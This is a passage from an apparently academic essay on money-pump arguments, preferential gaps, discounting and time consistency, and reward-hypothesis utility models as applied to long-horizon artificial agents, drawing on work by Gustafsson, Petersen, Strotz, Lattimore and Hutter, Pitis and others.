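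He also doesn't claim that money pumps are common. In his view, whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations she happens to meet, so one possible pump is enough to make her preferences irrational. But a prediction about artificial agents does depend on how likely the pumps are. If nobody ever makes the offers, the agent loses nothing and there is little reason to expect the inconsistency to disappear. Sometimes, though, an agent loses without anyone exploiting it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who wastes a lot of time in taxis.

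### Paying two prices for the same good

An agent that spends money in several areas can waste some of it even if no one exploits the agent with a series of offers. Suppose it funds two health programmes with $10 million each. The first saves one life per $1 million and the second saves one per $100,000, so together they save 110 people. Moving $1 million from the first programme to the second would save ten people instead of one. If the second programme can spend all $20 million at the same rate, it will save 200 people. In practice, the cost per life would probably rise as the easiest cases ran out, and the agent should stop moving money when saving one more life costs the same in both programmes.

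This is Yudkowsky's allocation argument, which section 1 introduced with the hospital's transplant and dialysis machines. The agent needs no foresight and only has to compare what its money does in different places. But the original split is wasteful only if a life counts the same in both programmes. Yudkowsky also counts as coherent an administrator who would sacrifice five grandparents to save one ten-year-old. If the expensive programme treats children and the cheap one treats old people, the original split fits the preferences of someone who values one child as much as ten old people.

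If we observe an agent trading two kinds of goods at only one rate, some set of values will always fit its behavior. The inconsistency appears when the agent trades the same goods at different rates. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with five apples and one orange. Because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for less, she has lost three apples, whatever an orange is worth to her.

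An agent that values more kinds of good has more room for such mistakes. With two kinds it has one exchange rate to set, but with ten it has 45, one for each pair. To rule out a losing round of trades, it must derive all 45 from nine relative values. If it set each rate separately, for instance because a different department handled each pair, some combination of trades would almost certainly leave it with less of one good and no more of any other.

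The allocation argument does not show that an agent must have a preference between every pair of outcomes. An administrator may have no idea how many old people a child is worth and still move money whenever doing so would save more people in one group and no fewer in the other. Once no such move is left, his spending fits some rate of exchange between children and old people, even though he never chose one.

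### Options the agent cannot compare

Completeness therefore needs a separate argument. Suppose the candidate can't compare a professorship in her home town at $5,000 (A) with a post abroad (B). If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer the home post once its salary rose to $5,100 (A+). But she can't compare A+ with B either, even though she prefers A+ to A. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap.

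*Why Not Subagents?* uses pizza toppings to explain why no utility function can represent such preferences if we treat a lack of preference as indifference. B would need the same utility as both A and A+, so A and A+ would have equal utility, although she prefers A+.

The simplest money pump against her has two steps. She holds A+, and the dean offers to exchange it for B. If she accepts, he offers to exchange B for A. She has no preference against either swap, so she may accept both and end up earning $100 a year less than if she had kept A+. Gustafsson calls this the single-souring money pump because only one option returns in a worse form.

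But her preferences don't force her to accept. If she tosses a coin at each step, she ends up with A one time in four. Suppose instead that the dean keeps offering to exchange her present post for the other one for $20, and that the fee never makes her prefer to stay. If she decides by coin toss, she accepts about half the offers, so 300 offers cost her about $3,000.

Gustafsson argues that she should refuse the very first swap. Accepting it could leave her with A, which is worse than A+, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to A+. This precaution defeats the single-souring pump, but he then uses it against her in a longer one. The candidate again holds the home post at $5,100, and the dean makes up to four offers, any of which ends the series if she accepts:

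1. The home post at $5,000.
2. The home post at $4,900.
3. The post abroad.
4. The post abroad at $100 less.

At the fourth offer, she might choose either the reduced post abroad or her present job, since she can't compare them. Refusing the third offer could leave her with the reduced post abroad when she could have had the full one, so the cautious choice is to accept it. Knowing this, she sees the second offer as a choice between $4,900 at home and the full post abroad, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could leave her with $4,900 when she could have had $5,000, so she accepts $5,000. She has given up $100 a year that she could have kept by refusing all four offers.

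In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a simple defence, in which the agent refuses any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If the candidate turns down the post abroad, she will not accept it later at $100 less, so refusing the third offer is no longer risky. If she turns down $5,000 at home, she will not accept $4,900 either. She ends up with her present salary or the full post abroad, and she prefers none of the available alternatives to either.

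The defence never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. It could do so only if every option she had left were worse than something she had given up, and with foresight she would have avoided that position. If her preferences are circular, however, the defence can require her to act against one. In the upfront pump, it would make her keep the full professorship at the last offer even though she prefers the assistant professorship she is being offered.

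*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns this idea into a formal rule. It extends a rule for single choices from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). Under Bradley's rule, the agent removes every option it likes less than another, and then every option it considers exactly as good as one it has removed. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans and adds that the agent may not follow a plan if it earlier preferred another plan that was acceptable at the time.

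Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with less than it could have had, whether it picks a favourite plan afresh at each step or predicts its own later choices. In the second case, the result also covers chance events whose probabilities depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The agent's preferences may be incomplete and even intransitive, but they must not contain a circle that includes a strict preference.

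Gustafsson rejects such rules mainly because of a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether a choice is rational can depend only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has passed up. In the single-souring pump, A+ is out of reach by the time of the second offer, so he regards letting it influence the choice as worrying about sunk costs. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, argues that Thornley's and Petersen's replies are grounds for doubting the principle. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* similarly objects that the standard assumptions rule out the obvious strategy of looking at the final outcomes and committing to a plan.

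The critics have the better case here. Considering sunk costs is harmful when it leads someone to choose an option she likes less. The candidate doesn't like A more than B, so she needs some other way to choose. Consulting her own record is no worse than tossing a coin, and it protects her from loss.

The defence depends on memory, but the candidate needs to remember only two figures, however many offers she receives: the highest salary she has refused at home and the highest she has refused abroad. More generally, if her strict preferences are transitive, she can forget a refused option once she refuses a better one, because the better one rules out everything the first did. She then has to remember only refused options among which she has no preference.

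This record stays short if the options fall into a few families, each ranked from best to worst, but otherwise it can grow with every offer. Suppose she never trades off pay against distance from home, and each of 300 offers pays slightly more and is slightly further away than the one before. No refusal makes any other redundant, so she has to remember all 300. Chance events add to what she has to remember, because Petersen's rule compares plans, and a plan includes what the agent would have done if things had turned out differently. An agent that loses its record could again accept an offer worse than one it has refused.

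A commenter under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule merely moves the completing of preferences to the first step. Petersen considers a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay when it started. He also proves a limit on how far the rule can make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete, even when unforeseen options keep appearing. The objection still has some force for anyone studying behaviour from outside. A single run of an agent with incomplete preferences can look just like a run of an agent with complete ones, so revealing the gap would take several runs from the same starting point. (Whether one can put such gaps to use in designing artificial agents is a question for the formal models.)

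### Risks that did not come about

In the Allais paradox, most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer the gamble if a coin is tossed first and heads means no prize either way. This pattern violates the independence axiom, and one of Gustafsson's money pumps can make someone with these preferences lose money.

Suppose a subject holds a ticket that depends on a coin toss. Heads pays nothing, and tails gives a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Before the toss, an exploiter offers to lock in the ticket for a $100 fee, ruling out any later trade. If the subject refuses and the coin lands tails, the exploiter will offer to swap the 90 per cent chance for a guaranteed $1 million.

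The subject knows that he would accept the million. Refusing to pay would therefore give him a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, and he prefers the ticket, even at a cost of $100, so he pays. But he could have had the same ticket for free by refusing both offers, so he is $100 worse off however the coin and the ticket turn out.

This money pump does not require complete or transitive preferences, but by itself it supports only a weak form of independence, which forbids outright reversals like the subject's. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs a stronger form, and Gustafsson's argument for that form also relies on completeness and transitivity.

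In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond used a principle he called consequentialism to defend independence. Under this principle, an agent should choose at each point by the consequences still possible, as if the rest of the decision were a new problem. If the coin lands tails, the subject faces a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and he should make it as he would if there had been no coin. If he must also be able to carry out his original plan, his preferences have to satisfy independence.

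Mark Machina, another economist, replied in 1989 that this assumes what it sets out to prove. People who violate independence care about the risks they ran, including those that didn't materialise. His example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. When her daughter wins, her son asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing to giving the treat away. She refuses because he has had his chance. A subject who thinks like her still wants the 90 per cent chance after tails, because it is part of the gamble he chose. He therefore turns down the million and doesn't need to pay for a lock.

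Edward McClennen's resolute chooser, described in a 1990 book, reaches the same result in another way. As Petersen explains, such an agent picks its favourite plan at the start and carries it out, even if it later prefers to do something else. A resolute subject would turn down the million although he wants it. The method also protects agents with circular preferences, because they can decide to refuse every offer and stick to that decision.

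Gustafsson examines six ways of being resolute and finds all of them implausible. If the agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about, he argues, it is irrational to act against them for the sake of an old plan. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, the agent avoids the loss only by giving up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit.

This argument doesn't show that resolute agents lose money, though it may be a good argument about rationality. A program can store a plan and carry it out, and it keeps its $100 even if following the plan is irrational. As a prediction about artificial agents, the independence argument therefore applies only to those that decide afresh at every step.

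The two defences require an agent to remember different things. A resolute agent has to remember its plan, while an agent like Machina's mother has to know which risks it has already run. After ten coin tosses, 1,023 other sequences could have happened but didn't, and the agent has to take them into account, though it may be able to summarise them.

Continuity has the weakest support. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but who would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. He says his argument here is only almost a money pump. Such a person will pay a fixed amount to remove an arbitrarily small risk. If she pays $20 each time to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, 300 payments cost her $6,000 and reduce her risk by about three in ten billion. She does get something she wants for her money, though the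 price looks extravagant.

### Whose loss it is

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has asked why an incoherent agent should regard the result of a money pump as a loss. The candidate ended up $60 poorer through three steps, each of which she considered an improvement. Judged by one of her preferences, she is worse off, but judged by three others taken together, she is better off. Grace sees no obvious reason for the candidate to change her preferences because of the first and ignore the other three.

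Grace suspects that even a small inconsistency can spread. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to her, it is worth both one apple and two apples. By chaining such exchanges, she can come to value almost anything at almost any amount. She can then justify making her preferences less coherent as easily as making them more coherent. Grace notes that people nevertheless seem to become more coherent over time, and she would like to know why. She also allows that the inconsistency might stay in one area.

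Gustafsson's answer in effect gives priority to one kind of comparison. If two outcomes are the same except that one is worse in some respect the agent cares about, then knowingly paying to end up with the worse one is irrational, whatever the agent's other preferences. Most people would accept this, but it is an extra premise that an agent with circular preferences need not share.

Grace's question is less troubling for the other axioms. The preferences of the candidate who can't compare the two posts don't imply that A is as good as A+, so by her own standards she has plainly lost $100 a year. The subject who paid to lock in his ticket has also plainly lost by his own standards. So the loss is clearest where an agent can avoid it by remembering what it turned down or by following a plan. It is most open to dispute for circular preferences, where an agent facing the upfront pump can escape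 only by overriding what it wants at the time.

An agent with only circular preferences has no standard of its own by which the payments are a loss, but a distant aim may supply one. Suppose the candidate is saving for a house, and this aim isn't part of any circle. The $6,000 she gives the dean is then a loss by her own standard, so she has a reason to change her preferences among contracts.

### What more time adds

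In most of these pumps, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of offers, so a small flaw can cause a large loss when there are many offers. The length of time doesn't itself matter, so an agent that makes two choices a century apart gives an exploiter fewer opportunities than one that trades all day. In the pump that ends with the first refusal, an agent with foresight loses nothing, however long the series is.

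Foresight is also harder over longer periods. The candidate can work backwards through 300 offers because they repeat the same three contracts and the dean has told her what is coming. Most long-term projects have neither advantage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that both maximise the function and satisfy the axioms. They also cite an argument that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have large downsides and little benefit. A capable agent might reasonably tolerate an inconsistency that costs $20 a year if finding and removing it would cost $1,000, but removing it would be worthwhile if the agent expected to face the problem for a century.

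The sure-loss argument is strongest against circular preferences and inconsistent trade-off rates. An agent has good reason to avoid circular strict preferences if it repeatedly faces opportunities for loss, cares about what it loses and can't bind itself to a plan. If it can also move resources between areas, it has good reason to trade them off at consistent rates. The weak form of independence follows for agents that treat each decision as a new problem. Completeness does not follow for agents that keep a record of what they have refused, and if an agent's preferences are incomplete, no single utility function may fit them.

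The effect of a longer horizon depends on the agent's memory. If an agent remembers everything relevant, more time creates no new way to exploit its incomplete preferences. But each time it forgets something relevant, or hands its work to a successor without the record, it may accept offers it would otherwise have refused. All these arguments also assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout the series of offers. This is a substantial assumption when the series is long, and some ways of discounting the future make preferences reverse simply because time has passed.

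## Discounting: keeping the same preferences as time passes

Suppose an agent values $A received D months from now at $A/(1 + 0.1D), so money is worth less to it the longer it has to wait. The agent can choose either $100 at month 12 or $130 at month 18.

| Date of comparison | Value of $100 at month 12 | Value of $130 at month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 45.5 | 46.4 |
| Month 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Month 12 | 100 | 81.3 |

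Today the agent plans to wait for the $130, but at month 12 it takes the $100. On each date a utility function ranks the two payments, so the agent would pass a test of coherence on any single date, but its preferences on different dates conflict. During the first two months the agent would pay a small fee to exchange a claim to the $100 for a claim to the $130, and after that it would pay another fee to reverse the exchange.

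An agent is time consistent if, when the time comes to act, it still prefers what it planned to do, provided it has learned nothing new. People often aren't. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. The planning argument assumed that an agent ends a run with the same utility function it started with. Without that assumption, an agent may begin a plan for the sake of a distant result, then abandon it before the result arrives.

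### Why the weights must be exponential

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who picks the best plan today, and remains free to reconsider, will stick to it if everything turns out as expected. He assumed that she knows for certain what each plan will bring. At every moment she values a plan by adding up the satisfaction it brings at each date, multiplied by a weight that depends only on how far away the date is. The satisfaction itself may vary with the calendar. (Strotz's example is champagne on his birthday.)

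Under these assumptions, she is sure to keep to her plans only if each further unit of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. The weight at delay D is then γ^D, where γ is the discount factor. Economists call this exponential discounting, or geometric discounting when time comes in steps. They call curves like 1/(1 + 0.1D) hyperbolic.

The proof is short if time comes in steps. Let w(D) be the weight at delay D, with w(0) = 1. How an agent ranks a reward D steps away against one a step later depends on the ratio w(D + 1)/w(D). When the earlier reward arrives, the same comparison depends on w(1)/w(0). If the two ratios differ, the agent will rank some pair of rewards one way in advance and the other way when the earlier one arrives. To rule this out, the ratio must be the same at every delay, so w(D) = w(1)^D. For the hyperbolic agent above, one more month of waiting reduces a reward's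 value by 9 per cent if the wait starts now, but by only 4 per cent if it starts in a year.

Time consistency doesn't require patience. With a monthly factor of 0.96, the $130 is worth 101.8 at month 12, so the agent waits for it. With a factor of 0.95, it is worth 95.6, so the agent takes the $100. Each agent would have made the same choice a year earlier.

Some kinds of concern for the future rule out exponential weights. Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* that a forward-looking person must care about her overall well-being in all future periods, not just her satisfaction at each moment, and that this makes her time inconsistent. Suppose she gives tomorrow's overall well-being a weight of one half and the next day's a quarter. Tomorrow's well-being already includes half of the next day's, so a pleasure two days away gets a total weight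 of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as a pleasure tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, she will give the later pleasure only half the weight of the immediate one.

### Naive agents, sophisticated agents and commitment

Strotz saw nothing plainly irrational in a person whose preferences conflict with those of her later self, so long as she takes the conflict into account. Later economists call an agent naive if it expects to follow its present plan and sophisticated if it correctly predicts that it won't.

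Suppose that today someone offers the agent a third option besides the two payments, $128 at month 18 with no chance to change its mind. The agent values this option at 45.7 today, slightly more than it values the $100 and slightly less than it values the $130.

| Agent | What it expects if it keeps the choice open | Response to the offer | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $130 at month 18 | Declines | $100 at month 12 |
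| Sophisticated | $100 at month 12 | Accepts | $128 at month 18 |
| Resolute (keeps to its first plan) | $130 at month 18 | Declines | $130 at month 18 |

The sophisticated agent does better than the naive one by its preferences today, but it gives up $2 because it can't rely on itself to wait. It would pay up to about 97 cents today for a device that forced it to hold out for the full $130. Strotz called this strategy precommitment. He had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest, and he thought that savings plans with poor returns attract people for the same reason.

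He also argued that people don't commit themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. Commitment is therefore least attractive for distant plans, since a longer wait leaves more time for something unforeseen to happen.

An agent that can't commit itself can still do what Strotz called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those it will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game with one player for each time step, in which every player discounts in its own way. They prove that for a wide range of environments there is at least one plan that no player would want to depart from when its turn comes. There may be several such plans, and some may be better than others.

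### Weights attached to dates

Strotz's result depends on the assumption that only delay matters. Lattimore and Hutter drop it and let the agent use a new list of weights at every step. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

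The agent may rescale all its remaining weights together, since that doesn't affect how it ranks plans, but it must not change any of them relative to the others. Any initial weights, however odd, will keep its preferences consistent over time if they stay attached to calendar dates. For example, the agent with the two payments could fix its weights today at 1/2.2 for month 12 and 1/2.8 for month 18. At month 12 it would still value the payments at 45.5 and 46.4, so it would wait.

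An agent that cares only about the state of the world at one fixed date meets this condition automatically, because it gives that date all the weight. Wentworth's planning agents are of this kind. But if an agent always cares about the state of the world ten years from now, the date it cares about keeps getting later.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly an agent can do when its planning window moves forward with time. At each step the agent can wait or collect a reward, but it can collect only once. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one prefers to wait at step one and collect 2/3 at step two. At step two it prefers to wait for 3/4. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never collects anything.

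If the same agent had a fixed lifetime of ten steps, it would wait until the tenth and collect 10/11. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.95 would collect 4/5 at the fourth step. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime to avoid such trouble, and describes time inconsistency as the result of bad planning, where the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. That is true of the agent that waits forever, but a sophisticated agent can predict itself perfectly and still disagree with its later self. In this game, a sophisticated agent that looks two steps ahead could wait once and collect 2/3 at step two, because it knows that if it waited again, its self at step three would wait too.

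Programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead and then plan again, as many chess engines do, have this kind of moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think it rarely does serious harm in games, presumably because few games reward endless delay. A long project seems much closer to their example if preparing a little more before starting is always worthwhile.

Small departures from time consistency do limited damage. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent's discount weights change by at most δ in total from each step to the next. Lattimore and Hutter show that by changing its plans over t steps, the agent loses at most about (t + 1)δ by its original standards, and they construct a case that comes close to this limit. Rounding errors in a discount factor are therefore mostly harmless, but the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does for errors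 in stored values.

### How far a discount factor reaches

With exponential discounting, a single number, the discount factor γ, determines how far ahead an agent's aims extend. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of that distance in steps.

| Discount factor per step | Scale in steps | Weight at step 100 | Weight at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | About 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
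| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A discount factor of 0.99 per step has the same effect as a 1 per cent chance of death at each step, for an agent that otherwise weights all times equally and doesn't care what happens after its death. Such an agent can expect to live about 100 steps, which is under two hours if a step takes a minute and more than three months if it takes a day.

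Discounting sets no sharp limit on how far ahead an agent looks, because a large enough reward makes up for any delay. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward at step 1,000 must be about 23,000 times as large as one now to count equally. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, reproduces figures for how much a dollar invested today must return to be worth investing. At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent per period, it must return $16 after 200 periods or about $1.1 million after 1,000. At 2.7 per cent, it must return $206 or about $372 billion. A difference in rates that hardly matters over ten periods can therefore greatly change how much weight the agent gives to the distant future.

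Discounting also limits how consistent an agent's stored values need to be. An error that enters n steps ahead is weighted by γⁿ, so errors of at most δ at each step add up to at most δ/(1 − γ), however long the run. By the same reasoning as for the 2δT bound, following those values loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.99, this bound is 200δ, the same as for an undiscounted run of 100 steps. The consistency an agent needs therefore depends on how far ahead its aims reach rather than how long it operates. An agent that discounts at 0.99 and works for a million steps faces no stricter requirement than an undiscounted agent that works for a hundred.

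A hyperbolic discounter can be impatient about the next few steps and still care more about the far future than an exponential one. The hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + 0.1D), where D is the delay in steps, gives a reward 1,000 steps away a weight of about 0.01. That is more than 200 times its weight under exponential discounting with a factor of 0.99 per step. The hyperbolic weights also have no finite sum, so the agent could assign infinite value to a small reward repeated forever.

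An exponential discounter may have perfectly consistent preferences and still carry out a destructive plan. In an example from Lauwers, an economy depends on a forest. Moderate cutting gives every generation a utility of 0.25 forever. Alternatively, n generations can hold back and get 0.1 each, the next n can cut at full capacity and get 1 each, and everyone after them gets nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best choice of n is 79, which gives a discounted total of about 30, compared with 25 for moderate cutting. At 0.999, the best n is about 798, so the forest lasts longer, but destroying it is still better than moderate cutting by the same proportion.

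### An endless future without discounting

If an agent counts rewards only up to some last date, it can give every date equal weight. Without a last date, the totals may be infinite. One unit of reward per step and two units per step both add up to infinity, so the totals don't rank the second above the first. In the game of waiting and collecting, an agent that doesn't discount has no best plan, because collecting one step later always brings a bit more.

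Discounting solves these problems, and Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, proved that it is hard to avoid. He started from simple postulates about a utility function over endless consumption programmes and derived impatience from them, at least for broad classes of programmes. Lauwers sets out a later version of the theorem, which has five conditions:

- Continuity: small changes to a stream make only small differences to its place in the ranking.
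- Sensitivity: what happens in the first period sometimes makes a difference.
- Independence: how the agent ranks what happens in some periods doesn't depend on what happens in the others.
- Stationarity: if two streams start with the same first period, deleting that period and moving everything else forward leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Monotonicity: a stream that is at least as good in every period is at least as good overall.

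A complete and transitive ranking of bounded streams that meets all five conditions must come from a discounted sum with a factor strictly between 0 and 1. Impatience therefore follows from the conditions and doesn't have to be assumed separately. Roughly, independence lets each period contribute separately to a sum, and stationarity makes each period's weight a fixed multiple of the one before. If that multiple were 1 or more, the sum for a constant stream would be infinite, so it couldn't serve as a utility function.

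Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, includes a theorem about rankings that avoid impatience by treating all dates equally, so that swapping the utilities of any two dates leaves a stream exactly as good. No such ranking can be complete, transitive and continuous while also placing one stream above another whenever it is higher at some date and never lower. According to Lauwers, Diamond credited the theorem to Menahem Yaari.

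One might give up continuity, a technical condition. Mathematicians can prove that such rankings exist, but Lauwers and William Zame showed that nobody can describe one explicitly, so no one could write a program that applies one.

A usable ranking that treats all dates alike must therefore leave some pairs of streams unranked. The overtaking criterion, for instance, ranks one stream above another if the first stream's running total stays ahead from some date onwards. It correctly ranks two units per step above one unit per step. But it cannot rank the stream 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … against 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, because their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …, and the lead changes at every step.

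This is awkward for the claim that agents with distant aims need coherent values. If an agent cares equally about all dates in an endless future, its preferences over all streams cannot be coherent, possible for it to compute, and always in favour of improvements. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. An agent that expects to stop after a billion steps doesn't have this problem, and an agent that leaves some streams unranked can still reject every plan that falls permanently behind another.

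### Aims with different discount factors

So far the agent has had one set of weights for everything it cares about. An agent whose aims cover many areas might well discount them differently. Suppose it has two aims that it weights equally, one with a factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.99, and money serves both equally well. The combined weight of a reward D steps away is

w(D) = (0.9^D + 0.99^D)/2.

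Waiting one step from now multiplies a reward's weight by 0.945, so 104 in one step is worth 98.3 and the agent takes 100 now. For a reward 20 steps away, 0.9^D has shrunk to 0.12 while 0.99^D is still 0.82, so waiting one more step multiplies the combined weight by about 0.978. At the start, the agent therefore prefers 104 at step 21 to 100 at step 20. But if it weights the two aims equally again when step 20 arrives, it takes the 100. The reversal comes from combining the aims, since each one discounts exponentially and would never reverse its preference on its own.

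In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) consider people who share one stream of consumption and discount it at different rates. They prove that any efficient method of combining the people's utilities must be time inconsistent unless it follows only one person's utility. (A method is efficient if it never chooses a stream when everyone would prefer another.) *Collective Time Preferences*, also by Jackson and Yariv, extends the result to a single decision maker with several "personalities", who must be time inconsistent too. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, where subjects acted as social planners, three quarters of the subjects showed a bias towards the present and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent.

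*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how much an artificial agent can lose from this. Every day the agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3. Its daily discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work.

| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
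| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. But the next day it faces the same table and plays again, so it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

To stop this, the agent can multiply the weight of each aim by that aim's own discount factor after every step. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9, so another day of play is worth 0.25 and a day of work 0.27. From then on the agent works, as it planned. In the money example, the same method gives the two aims weights of 0.12 and 0.82 at step 20, and the agent waits for the 104. The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each aim.

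The method works because it gives up something that Jackson and Yariv's theorem takes for granted. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, separate three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Time consistency: a plan that is best today is still best later.
- Time invariance: the agent ranks future streams in the same way whatever the date.
- Stationarity: judged from a single date, putting the same period in front of two streams and delaying the rest doesn't change their ranking.

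Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. An agent that combines aims with different discount factors violates stationarity at the start, so its preferences can't be both time-invariant and time-consistent. Millner and Heal object that Jackson and Yariv tacitly assume time invariance and so rule out the time-consistent solution. To have all three properties, the agent must either follow a single aim in every decision or apply a common discount factor to all its aims, whatever discount factors those aims have separately.

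Millner and Heal think that time invariance is often the one to give up. They imagine identical twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha doesn't. A planner who gave the twins equal weight again at 70 would want to transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada, even though each had used her own money as she wanted.

For a single agent, though, giving up time invariance has a large effect over a long run. After 100 steps, the aim with a discount factor of 0.9 has only 0.007 per cent of the combined weight, and the agent acts almost entirely on the aim with a factor of 0.99. An agent that combines its aims consistently eventually follows whichever one discounts the future least. This happens because the agent keeps to the combination it chose at the start, even though the separate aims don't change.

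Pitis warns that the preferences of the first moment then decide everything that follows. He proposes a compromise in which the agent carries over most of its accumulated weights at each step and mixes in a small share of its current ones. In a version of the work-and-play example, the agent gradually comes to like playing occasionally. If it carries over 95 per cent, it plays once, works for 23 days, and then plays every tenth day. This slight inconsistency gives the agent a good deal of flexibility with little loss of value. Judged by its original preferences, the plan is worth 3.163, compared with 3.2 for playing one day and then working for ever. If the agent carries nothing over, the value falls to 2.635.

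### Changes of mind with a good reason

An agent that planned to wait for $130 and then takes $100 may still be time consistent. Suppose it discounts at 0.96 a month and learns at month 12 that there is a one-in-five chance the debtor will never pay. The $130 is now worth 81.4 to it instead of 101.8. Its policy has always been to wait unless the debt looks doubtful. One can distinguish new information from a change in preferences by asking whether the agent would have approved of the choice at the outset if told what it was going to learn. Strotz made the same distinction when he assumed that expectations come true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* also treats a lack of information separately from preferences that defeat the agent's own long-term concerns.

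Sometimes the new information is hard to notice. Suppose an agent doesn't discount at all but may die. At the start, it thinks it is equally likely to be in a dangerous world, where it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step, or a safer one, where the chance is 1 per cent. A reward D steps away is worth having only if the agent is still alive, which has probability (0.9^D + 0.99^D)/2. This is the same curve as for the agent with two aims. Like that agent, it prefers 100 now to 104 a step later, but plans to choose 104 at step 21 over 100 at step 20.

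But this agent carries out its plan. If it is alive at step 20, the probability that it lives in the safer world has risen from 50 to 87 per cent. Its chance of surviving one more step is then about 0.978, so it waits for the 104. Updating on its own survival changes the weights in the same way as Pitis's method.

Two agents can give identical answers to every question about delay on the first day even if only one of them will keep to its plans. Telling them apart, whether they are people or language models, requires measuring their discount curves more than once, on different dates, and knowing something about what they learned in between.

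## Utility models of artificial agents with long horizons

Formal models of artificial agents usually assume a utility function from the start rather than basing it on such measurements. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical scores called rewards, researchers usually assume that the utility of a history is the sum of the rewards along it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton generalised this assumption in his reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of one reward signal.

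### When a goal is a sum of rewards

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences fit the reward hypothesis. Their outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give a utility function over these histories, and we can define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises that utility. But then the agent may have to remember the whole history to know what the next step is worth.

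For the reward to depend only on the current step, preferences must meet a fifth condition. Take any step t and two possible continuations, A and B, and write t·A for the history that begins with t and continues as A. The condition is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations, or wipe it out, but it can't reverse it. (Bowling and colleagues state the condition as indifference between certain lotteries, so that it doesn't presuppose utilities.) They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when, for some reward function r,

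u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

If γ is 1 everywhere, utility is a plain sum of rewards, and if γ is a constant below 1, it is the discounted sum described in the previous section.

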